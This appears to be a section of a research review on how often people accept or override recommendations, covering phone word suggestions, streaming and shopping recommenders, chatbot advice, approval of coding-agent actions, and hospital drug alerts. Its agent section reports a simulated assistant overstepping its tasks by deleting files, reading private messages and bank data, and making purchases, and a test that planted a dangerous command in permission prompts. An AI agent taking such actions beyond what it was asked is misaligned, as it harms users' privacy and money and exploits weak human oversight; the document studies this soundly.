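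Typing a word is often faster than picking it from the suggestion bar. Picking saved an average of 3.43 characters per phrase, but picked words took 2.09 seconds longer than the average word. The size of this difference is doubtful, because picked words were longer than most and the paper's average of 4.98 seconds per word doesn't fit its typing speed of 33 words a minute, which works out to 1.8 seconds per word. The direction is more believable, because other researchers have also found that picking is slower. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, cite evidence that selecting a suggestion can take up to three times as long as pressing a key, and that people check the bar much more often than they pick from it, so most checks take time without saving any typing.

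*Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023), an analysis of 15,162 phone users, found that slower typists used word suggestions more and that doing so slowed them down further. They may have had reasons other than speed, since people also use suggestions to check a spelling or to get a capital letter or an apostrophe without hunting for the key. Li and Feit built a simulated typist that learns when to use suggestions. It came close to people's average behaviour only when they built in a preference for suggestions, separate from any gain in speed or accuracy. Without that preference, it picked suggestions less than half as often.

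Published pick rates vary widely, partly because studies use different units. Palin and colleagues found that users of typing aids took 10% of their words from the suggestion bar. They contrast this with about 1.6% in the three-week field study, and suggest that their own participants were more used to their keyboards. But the 1.6% is a share of keystrokes, not words. It equals one pick for every 63 keystrokes, or roughly one word in ten at about six keystrokes per word, so the two studies agree.

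Li and Myers, in *A Need-finding Study for Understanding Text Entry in Smartphone App Usage*, logged 17 people for about two weeks in 2016. Completions and suggestions supplied 37% of the characters they entered but only 8% of the actions that added text, because each pick adds about seven characters, compared with one per key press. Measured per word, the rate would still be around 35%, far above the rates in the other studies. The figure probably includes text that apps filled in automatically, such as web addresses.

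Longer suggestions raise a further problem because people can keep only part of one. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021) reports that people writing emails edited 21.3% of the phrases they had accepted. In the copying study, people changed only 48 of the 2,956 words they had picked, or 1.6%. The comparison is rough, because people have less reason to change their words when copying than when writing. But an edited phrase would count as a success in a log that records only acceptances, even if the writer kept just two words of it.

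## How much of what people watch and buy comes from recommendations

Netflix has attributed about 80% of its viewing hours to recommendations, and YouTube has attributed about 70% of its watch time to them. Both figures describe how people reached a video, and people might have watched many of the same videos anyway. Estimates of how much activity recommendations cause are much lower. Replacing Netflix's recommendations with random titles would cut viewing by about 16%, and at least three-quarters of the page views that come from Amazon's recommendations would probably occur without them.

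### Where the company figures come from

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the company's recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed", with the other 20% coming from search. The 80% figure is now eleven years old.

"Influences choice" is a broad phrase, and Netflix's recommender includes the algorithm that orders the Continue Watching row, where people go back to things they have already started. Suppose someone searches for a series, watches the first episode, and returns through that row for nine more. Recommendations account for 90% of the hours if Netflix counts the row the viewer clicked, and for none if it counts how the viewer first found the series. Netflix gave the 80% figure without explaining which method it used.

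Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) still use the figure in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, where they write that recommendations drive about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026. The hours come from a July 2026 shareholder letter, but the percentage comes from the 2015 paper. People now watch about five times as many hours a day as they did then, and the share may have changed too.

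YouTube's figure comes from remarks by Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, at the CES technology show in January 2018. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) reported it as 70% of watch time and contrasted this with search. Two copies of the original CNET story give different figures, with "more than 75 percent" in CBS News' *CES* (2018) and "more than 70 percent" in VideoNuze's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch*. Mohan also gave 70% in an interview with Cheddar, so that figure is probably right.

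It is unclear whether the 70% includes videos that start automatically when the last one ends. YouTube plays those by default, whereas viewers have to click on the videos in the sidebar. Measuring watch time also gives long videos more weight. Someone who watches nine one-minute clips they searched for and then clicks on a recommended 21-minute video and watches it all has spent 70% of their time on recommendations, but only one of the ten videos they chose was recommended.

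### What would count as an override

In 2015, the Netflix homepage had about 40 rows of up to 75 titles each, or as many as 3,000 suggestions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt cite consumer research in which a typical member looked at 10 to 20 titles and lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds.

| What the analyst counts | Suggestions | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every title on the page | 3,000 | 2,999 | 99.97% |
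| Titles the viewer looked at | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| The page as a whole | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In the first two rows, a skipped title counts as a rejection, which is usually wrong. A person can watch only one thing at a time and may come back for another title tomorrow. Netflix also expects people to skip most of the page. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that Netflix varies the rows on its page so that members can easily skip titles that suit a different mood or someone else in the household.

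Searching is closer to an override, because the viewer ignores the recommendations on the page and asks for something else. But the title they want may already be thirty rows down the page. When someone searches for a film that Netflix doesn't have, the search results are recommendations too.

The 80% figure leaves out people who give up and do something else, which is the clearest way to turn down the whole page. If 100 people open Netflix, 40 play something from the homepage, 10 play something they searched for and 50 leave, then 80% of plays come from recommendations even though half of the people rejected everything they saw.

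### Views that would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of clicks on recommendations would not show how much people watch or buy because of them. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a hat listed beside them and clicks on it. This person probably wanted winter clothing in general and, without the recommendation, might have searched for a hat and chosen the same one. The problem is inherent in "customers who bought this also bought" lists, which work by finding things that the same people want.

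Sharma and colleagues analysed 23 million visits to Amazon product pages by 2.1 million people between September 2013 and May 2014. About 30% of the visits came through recommendations. For shoes and clothing, the share was over half.

To estimate how many of these visits the recommendations caused, they looked for products with a sudden jump in direct traffic, such as a book whose author had just been on television. They kept only cases where direct traffic to the recommended product stayed flat, which suggests that the new visitors had no special interest in it. Any extra clicks on the recommendation are then probably due to the recommendation itself:

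Causal click rate = extra recommendation clicks ÷ extra visits to the first product

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 4,000 products that had sudden jumps in visits and found that at least 75% of recommendation traffic would probably have occurred without the recommendations. Suppose a product page normally gets 100 visits and 10 clicks on a recommended item, and a television appearance brings 1,000 more visits but only 25 more clicks. The recommendation then causes clicks on 2.5% of visits, which accounts for 2.5 of the usual 10 clicks. The other 75% would have happened anyway.

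If the same proportion held for all of Amazon's recommendations, they would cause at most 7.5% of product views (a quarter of 30%). That fits an earlier experiment cited by Sharma and colleagues, in which 600,000 people on a Latin American shopping site were randomly assigned to see recommendations or not for a month. Those who saw them viewed 5% to 9% more pages. However, products that suddenly become popular may not be typical. The Amazon data also came only from Internet Explorer users who had installed a Microsoft toolbar, and covered page views rather than purchases. In another experiment that Sharma and colleagues describe, personalized recommendations on a mobile games platform may have raised sales by up to 3.6%.

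### How much less people would watch on Netflix

The most detailed estimates for streaming come from *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026). They are based on 35 days of viewing by about two million US Netflix users, who could choose from around 7,000 titles.

They built a model in which each person, each day, either picks one title or watches nothing. Every title has a score for every person:

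Score = fit with the person's tastes + a bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

The model estimates a person's tastes from what they have watched before. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage. A higher score for a title makes the person more likely to pick it over the others and over watching nothing.

The effect of a recommendation is hard to separate from people's tastes because Netflix recommends titles to people who already seem likely to watch them. Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn what people like, and Zielnicki and colleagues use this variation. They assume that, after accounting for the information the recommender had about a person, the remaining differences in what it showed are effectively random.

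An experiment with eight groups of about a million users each tested the model. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from some categories and fewer from others. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did switch to, which is good evidence that it can predict the effects of modest changes to the homepage. Replacing the whole recommender is a much bigger change, and nobody has tested the model on that.

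| If Netflix replaced its recommender with | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization, a method Netflix used in 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. Concentration is an index that rises when a few titles account for more of the viewing. Matrix factorization describes each person and each title with a short list of numbers, learned from everyone's viewing, and uses them to predict who will like what. The researchers used a basic, untuned version, so a more carefully built one might lose less than 4%.

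The 16% and 80% figures are compatible. With random recommendations, people could still search for titles and resume series from the Continue Watching row, which the simulation doesn't change. Some would also find something they liked among the random titles. Because the simulation still includes recommendations, it doesn't show what people would do with only a search box.

Engagement also stays the same when a person watches a different title, such as a sitcom instead of a documentary. Recommendations could therefore have a large effect on what people watch and a small effect on whether they watch. The concentration figures suggest this too. Under a popularity ranking, people would watch 12% less often, but their viewing would be concentrated on far fewer titles.

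Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because the bonus partly reflects users' trust in the current recommender. If Netflix started recommending titles at random, people would presumably learn to ignore the homepage and the bonus would shrink, but the simulation keeps it fixed.

Five of the paper's six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the company's data. Netflix has an interest in showing that its recommender is valuable, although 16% is much less impressive than the 80% people already cite. The paper makes no claim about how much users benefit.

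A randomized experiment supports the idea that better recommendations change viewing a little. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, ran it for 60 days in early 2025 with 8.56 million subscribers. One group kept the old recommender while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%. They also raised the share of sessions whose first play came from a recommendation, rather than from search, a saved list or something already under way. That share rose by 0.5% in relative terms, so 60% would become 60.3%. As with Kakao Mobility's new routes, the suggestions had improved, so people may have followed them more often without trusting the recommender more.

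### Why recommended titles get watched

People are much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than the average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues split this difference into three parts.

- **Selection (51.3%).** Netflix recommends a title to people who were already more likely to watch it.
- **Exposure (6.8%).** Putting a title in front of anyone, even a person chosen at random, makes them somewhat more likely to watch it.
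- **Targeting (41.9%).** A recommendation has a bigger effect on the people Netflix chooses than on the average user.

These percentages are shares of a difference between two groups, not shares of viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues found that recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. If, for example, that chance rises from 10 to 30 in 100,000, the published percentages imply the other two figures.

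| 100,000 people | How many watch the title |
|---|---|
| Average users, not recommended | 10 |
| Average users, recommended | 30 |
| Users Netflix would target, not recommended | 161 |
| Users Netflix would target, recommended | 304 |

The total difference is 304 − 10 = 294 viewers. Selection accounts for 161 − 10 = 151 of them, and exposure accounts for 30 − 10 = 20. Targeting accounts for the other 143 − 20 = 123, because the recommendation adds 143 viewers among targeted users and 20 among average users.

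Of the 304 people who watch the title after Netflix recommends it, 161 (53%) would have watched it anyway. The other 47% watch it because of the recommendation. This share is far higher than 16% because many of them would otherwise have watched something else on Netflix.

The small exposure share is evidence that people don't just watch whatever Netflix puts in front of them. In the example, 99,970 of the 100,000 average users ignore the recommendation. The sizes of the three parts also depend on the algorithm. They would be about equal with matrix factorization, and exposure would account for nearly everything with random recommendations.

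Differences in taste are enough to produce a targeting effect, so the targeting share doesn't show that some people are more inclined to trust recommendations. The model gives everyone the same bonus for a given title, but that bonus has a bigger effect on people who are closer to watching. In a simplified version with one title and the option of watching nothing, a bonus of 1 raises a keen viewer's chance of watching from 4.7% to 11.9%, but an indifferent viewer's only from 0.2% to 0.7%.

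Selection may include the effects of earlier recommendations. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by researchers who studied music, argues that recommendations shape people's preferences as well as reflecting them. The Netflix model infers tastes from past viewing, much of which started with a recommendation. If Netflix introduced someone to Korean dramas last year, the model now treats that taste as their own. This is reasonable for predicting what they will watch tonight, but it understates how much the recommender has influenced them over the years.

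### What happens when a bot follows every recommendation

Researchers studying YouTube have mostly asked whether its recommendations lead people to extreme political videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues compared what real people watched with what they would have seen if they had blindly followed the recommendations.

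The study used the viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel of American web users. For each person, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed simple rules instead. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

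On average, the accounts that only followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for people who watched mainstream news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

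These heavy viewers of partisan videos were therefore making their own choices as well as following YouTube's recommendations. They subscribed, searched, followed links from elsewhere, or picked the more partisan videos from the recommendations they saw. Viewers who did the last would be logged as constantly accepting recommendations, even though they were doing most of the choosing.

The study doesn't measure what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender, because the real histories already include recommendations that people followed. It also doesn't measure total watch time, so it can't be used to check the 70% figure. It deliberately oversampled far-right viewers, who made up about three-quarters of the 125 people but about 1% of the histories in the panel.

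Recommendations can change what people watch when people can choose only from what is recommended. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a site resembling YouTube and ran three experiments with 7,851 people in total. After each video, participants chose from four recommendations, which were either politically balanced or slanted towards the video they had just watched. The slant changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political opinions over the following week. Participants had no search box or subscriptions, so they had fewer ways to override the recommender than YouTube users do.

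### When the recommended product is worse

Banker and Khetani (2019) tested what people do when a recommendation is plainly bad, which the studies above don't show. In the five experiments in *Algorithm Overdependence*, shoppers often took recommended products that were worse than others on offer.

In the first, 157 people chose one of six portable chargers. Two of the chargers were identical to two others except that they cost more or held less charge. Participants first answered questions about their habits, supposedly so that an algorithm could find the best match. In fact, the researchers decided at random whether to recommend the good chargers, the inferior ones or none.

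| Recommendation | Share who chose an inferior charger |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Good chargers | 8% |
| Inferior chargers | 49% |

The catch rate was therefore about 51%. Participants could recognize an inferior charger, since only 9% chose one without a recommendation. The bad recommendation led about 40% of them to choose one they would otherwise have avoided. Banker and Khetani conclude from the five experiments that people defer because they believe the algorithm knows more about the product than they do. People who chose an inferior charger were less confident in their choice (65%, compared with 74% for everyone else), so some may have had doubts and followed the recommendation anyway.

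Real shopping differs in ways that could make the effect smaller. The participants were mostly young and took part for course credit, so a poor choice had little consequence for them. They had just told the algorithm about themselves, which gave them a reason to think its recommendation reflected something they had missed. Real shoppers can also read reviews, recognize brands and return what they don't like. An earlier study of recommendations by experts, which Banker and Khetani discuss, found the opposite effect. People who received a bad recommendation became more likely to choose the better product.

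Other differences could make it larger. In the experiment, the better charger was one of only six on the list. An online shop may have hundreds, so a shopper may never see the better one. Shops also have reasons to recommend products with higher profit margins.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of Lee's research on actual retail, online recommenders can boost sales of products with low customer ratings. This doesn't show that shoppers are making mistakes, because a low-rated product may still be the best one for a particular buyer. The 49% is best read as evidence that a recommendation alone can lead many people to a worse product, not as an estimate of how often this happens in shops.

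### Overriding the feed itself

People can also override a recommender through its controls. Many services have a "not interested" button, and some social networks let people see posts in chronological order. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (analysing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests).

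These choices, like switching a system off, barely affect an ordinary override rate. A person who sees 200 posts a day and switches to a chronological feed turns down about 73,000 personalized suggestions over the next year with one action.

Platforms don't appear to publish regular figures on how many people choose feeds without profiling. Low uptake would be hard to interpret anyway, because people may not know the option exists or may find the alternative less useful. The Netflix estimate gives a rough idea of how much less useful it could be, since showing everyone the same popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%. Social networks are different because a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts users have chosen to follow.

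Pressing "not interested" overrides one suggestion, but it can also show trust in the recommender, because there is little point in pressing it unless you expect future suggestions to improve. Someone who has given up on the recommender may just scroll past, which leaves no record of an objection.

People also steer feeds through what they watch, like and skip. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided something to influence what other people see. The sample is small, and the question was whether people had ever done this, not how often. These actions look the same as ordinary ones in a log. A person might play a video they don't enjoy to help its creator, or skip one they like so that the platform doesn't show them many more like it.

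## How often people follow chatbots and approve what AI agents do

In a British trial, three-quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said weeks later that they had followed its advice, but so did 60% of those who had only chatted about a hobby. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of the individual actions it asks about but reject 39% of its plans. People supervising a simulated personal assistant refused far more of its actions, largely because it overstepped its instructions so often.

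### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, the institute had 2,302 UK adults each chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers assigned about one in nine to a control group that discussed a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants came back and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

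| Conversation | Said they followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobby or interest (control group) | 59.5% |
| Personal problem, all participants | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, chatbot without personal details | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, chatbot with personal details | 77.7% |

The control group also received some advice, because the chatbot made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even in chats about hobbies. Someone who talked about board games might have heard of a new one and bought it. But 59.5% is high for a chat that was not set up to give advice. Some participants may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and both could inflate the 75.6% as well. The 16-point gap between the groups compares two kinds of advice rather than advice with no advice, so it doesn't measure the chatbot's influence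 either.

The trial also counted people, not suggestions. A 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and a person who acted on just one could fairly say they had followed the advice. Suppose someone receives ten suggestions and has a 13% chance of acting on each, independently of the others. The chance of acting on at least one is:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

With six or seven suggestions, it would be 57% to 62%. The chatbot gave more advice in the personal conversations than in the hobby ones, so the gap between the groups could arise even if everyone was equally likely to follow any given suggestion.

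Some of the quarter who didn't follow the advice may have forgotten it or had no chance to try it, rather than overriding it. Some of those who did follow it would have done the same thing anyway. However, people were more likely to follow advice they rated as surprising, which suggests they weren't only reporting what they had already planned.

Giving the chatbot a participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers raised the rate by about four percentage points, though the plausible range is from almost zero to eight. Instructing it to give more concrete or more cautious advice made no clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues think personalization could matter more in commercial chatbots, which may draw on months of earlier conversations.

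People were most likely to follow advice on problems of intermediate severity, but 62% followed it even on the most severe. The researchers also scored the stakes of the advice by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. They found no reliable difference in how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice, and conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

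That conclusion may be too strong. An AI model scored the stakes of only the most prominent piece of advice in each conversation. If the chatbot told someone to change careers and update their CV, they might have only updated the CV and still answered yes. The researchers also couldn't assign severity or stakes at random, and most participants brought fairly ordinary problems.

A filter blocked potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial can't show how well people reject bad advice. Measuring that takes experiments that plant faulty answers. The high rate also doesn't show that the advice was worth following. At the follow-up, the people who had discussed a personal problem had no better well-being than the hobby group.

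### How permission prompts work

A chatbot gives advice that the user has to carry out, while an AI agent can act by itself under the user's supervision, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which edit a programmer's files and run commands.

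Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, drafts a change and prepares a command to run the test again. Before a step that could alter something, the software can pause and show the proposed edit or command in a permission prompt. The programmer can approve it, refuse it, or tell the software to stop showing prompts for commands of that kind.

Some agents also ask for approval of larger pieces of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 paper on how people control agents, describes two such checkpoints in the coding agent Devin. Users first review a plan and later a pull request, which is a set of changes ready to go into a project.

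A permission prompt offers a suggestion, as a phone's suggestion bar does, but if the programmer ignores it, the agent keeps waiting. Approving is the quickest way to get on with the work.

### Why users approve prompts but reject plans

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval figure of 93%. Other agent makers don't appear to have published comparable rates.

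Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through prompts by reflex. They may, but as with autocorrect, a high acceptance rate isn't enough to show that they do. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and users refused only those, they would approve 99.9% of prompts. The actual rate is lower, probably because many refusals are of safe commands that users didn't want.

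The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, the user's rules allow 800 of them, and the user refuses six of the other 200. The user has overridden 3% of prompts but 0.6% of actions.

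People have more reasons to reject a plan. It covers a whole approach, which the programmer may have opinions about, and it arrives before the agent has done much work. Users may also reject a plan to change one step, so the 39% probably includes many plans that they mostly liked.

Independent logs also show people stepping in at this point. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their work with coding agents from several companies. Finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. (A turn runs from the user's request until the agent stops.)

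### The planted command

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

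Even the 13.6% refusal rate may overstate how many testers noticed the danger, because people sometimes refuse harmless commands too. If the testers refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, only about 11% would have had to notice the danger to produce that rate. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused other prompts.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Growing fatigue or habit would explain the difference. But testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. Fifty prompts isn't many for regular users, who spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to another analysis by Anthropic.

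The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers do, because they weren't working on their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for a new default that replaces most prompts with an automated check. The test is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when they have little to lose, but much weaker evidence of how often programmers would do so when working with their employer's database.

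### What programmers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose more than one description of their behaviour.

| Description | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
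| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

One interviewee said that reviewing everything would defeat the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many respondents say they save their attention for the most important prompts. About three-quarters say they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. More than half said they would never grant an agent full administrator access.

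If people do this well, they could approve nearly everything and still catch most of the dangerous commands. The planted-command test suggests that they don't do it well, but its participants were different people with less at stake. The survey asked people about their own habits, but it relied on volunteers to report them.

Reading an approval prompt carefully may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. These are counts of reports, so they don't show how often ordinary approvals go wrong.

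Finished work can be hard to judge too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people, participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects in an agent's code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when checking a list of an agent's steps.

### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

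A log of refused approval prompts would not include this second kind of override, stopping the agent halfway through a task. Someone who turns off every prompt can still do this. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

Part of the change may come from differences between people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five or more a day, weekends included. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before that point. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

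People often interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than overriding it. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical information or made corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves.

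A better agent can also reduce the need to step in. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Corrections after the work is done

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But they pushed back on 45.7% of turns after the agent stopped, by sending a next message that corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The second figure is approximate because an AI model classified the messages.

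Together with Anthropic's figures, this gives very different override rates for the same product.

| What the user is responding to | How the user objects | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A single action that needs permission | Refuses it | 3% |
| A turn in progress | Interrupts it | 4.5% to 9% |
| A plan | Rejects it | 39% |
| A finished turn | Pushes back | 46% |

The last row covers more than overrides, since a programmer who reports that a button still doesn't work hasn't necessarily rejected the agent's approach. Still, users object to nearly half of what the agent has just done but almost never object at permission prompts, so looking only at the prompts would understate how often they object.

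People also override agents by discarding their code. Across all agents in the dataset, 59.4% of the lines they wrote ended up in the version the programmer saved to the project. Programmers deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, people kept 65% of its lines. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less careful checking.

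The share of code kept was 44.3% in the April 2026 version of the dataset and had risen by September. But by then the dataset had more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so the increase doesn't show that individual programmers became more willing to keep agents' code.

The dataset probably understates how often users reject an agent's work, because it usually omits sessions in which they abandoned all of it. It also covers only public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions. About 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

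### Agents for everyday tasks

For agents that handle email, travel and shopping, the best figures come from a simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks.

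One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action by an AI agent. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones.

| Action beyond the task | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
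| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

If every action beyond the task counts as wrong, the catch rate was 60% and the false override rate was 6%. But some people may have been glad to have the insurance or the phone call, so approving those actions wasn't necessarily a mistake.

These participants refused about 27% of all actions, nine times the rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of that difference could come from how often the assistant overstepped. If only one action in 100 had gone beyond the task, and people had refused actions within and beyond the task at the same rates as they did here, they would have refused about 6% overall. They also made only 18 decisions, averaging eight seconds each, with no real money or messages at stake.

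Another group of 35 people first set rules for when the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private information. For each kind of action, they could choose "always allow", "never allow" or "ask". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked to do something beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time.

Some of this is selection, because people who objected most strongly could choose "never" and avoid the prompt. But even counting the actions that rules blocked, 60% of the actions that went beyond the task were allowed in the rule-setting group, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the people with rules saw fewer prompts. The two groups may have differed from the start, though, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without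 random assignment.

People also step in when an agent has made no technical mistake. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that participants corrected errors and broke agents out of loops, but also intervened over preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some who asked an agent to buy toothpaste, for instance, specified a brand only after seeing it pick one they didn't want. Others took control before the agent could make a mistake they couldn't undo.

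## Where professionals override often, and whether it helps

Clinicians override about 80% of the drug-interaction warnings that appear when they prescribe. Judges in one American city released more than half of the defendants whom an algorithm recommended detaining, and most of those judges did worse than the algorithm would have alone. Merchants who overrode a car-parts retailer's software lowered profits in one experiment, but merchants who adjusted its forecasts raised them in another.

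### Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks the order against the patient's records. If it finds a possible allergy, a risky dose or an interaction with another drug, a warning interrupts the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the warning often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning.

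Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug interaction warnings, according to a review of 44 studies by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies that also covers warnings about allergies, doses and other risks, found rates from 46% to 96%.

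These rates are high partly because the software warns clinicians only after they have chosen a drug, and only if something about that choice looks wrong. Every warning counted in these rates therefore conflicts with what the clinician was about to do. A fair comparison is with Tsuchiya and Baba's crowd workers, who kept their own answer 46% to 67% of the time when the AI disagreed with them.

Dismissing the warning is also the quickest way to finish the order, so inattention raises the override rate here but lowers it for Claude Code's permission prompts.

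Clinicians see so many warnings that they are likely to stop paying attention. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million warnings in two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95%. For inpatients, the software issued 323 warnings per 100 drugs ordered, so a doctor who ordered ten drugs would see about 32. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, causing clinicians to miss the warnings that could prevent harm.

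Doctors sometimes override a warning but still follow its advice. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings. For 33% of the overrides, doctors said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and for another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, they were following the advice while keeping the drug, and the true override rate was about 37%. But some doctors may have picked whichever reason let them continue.

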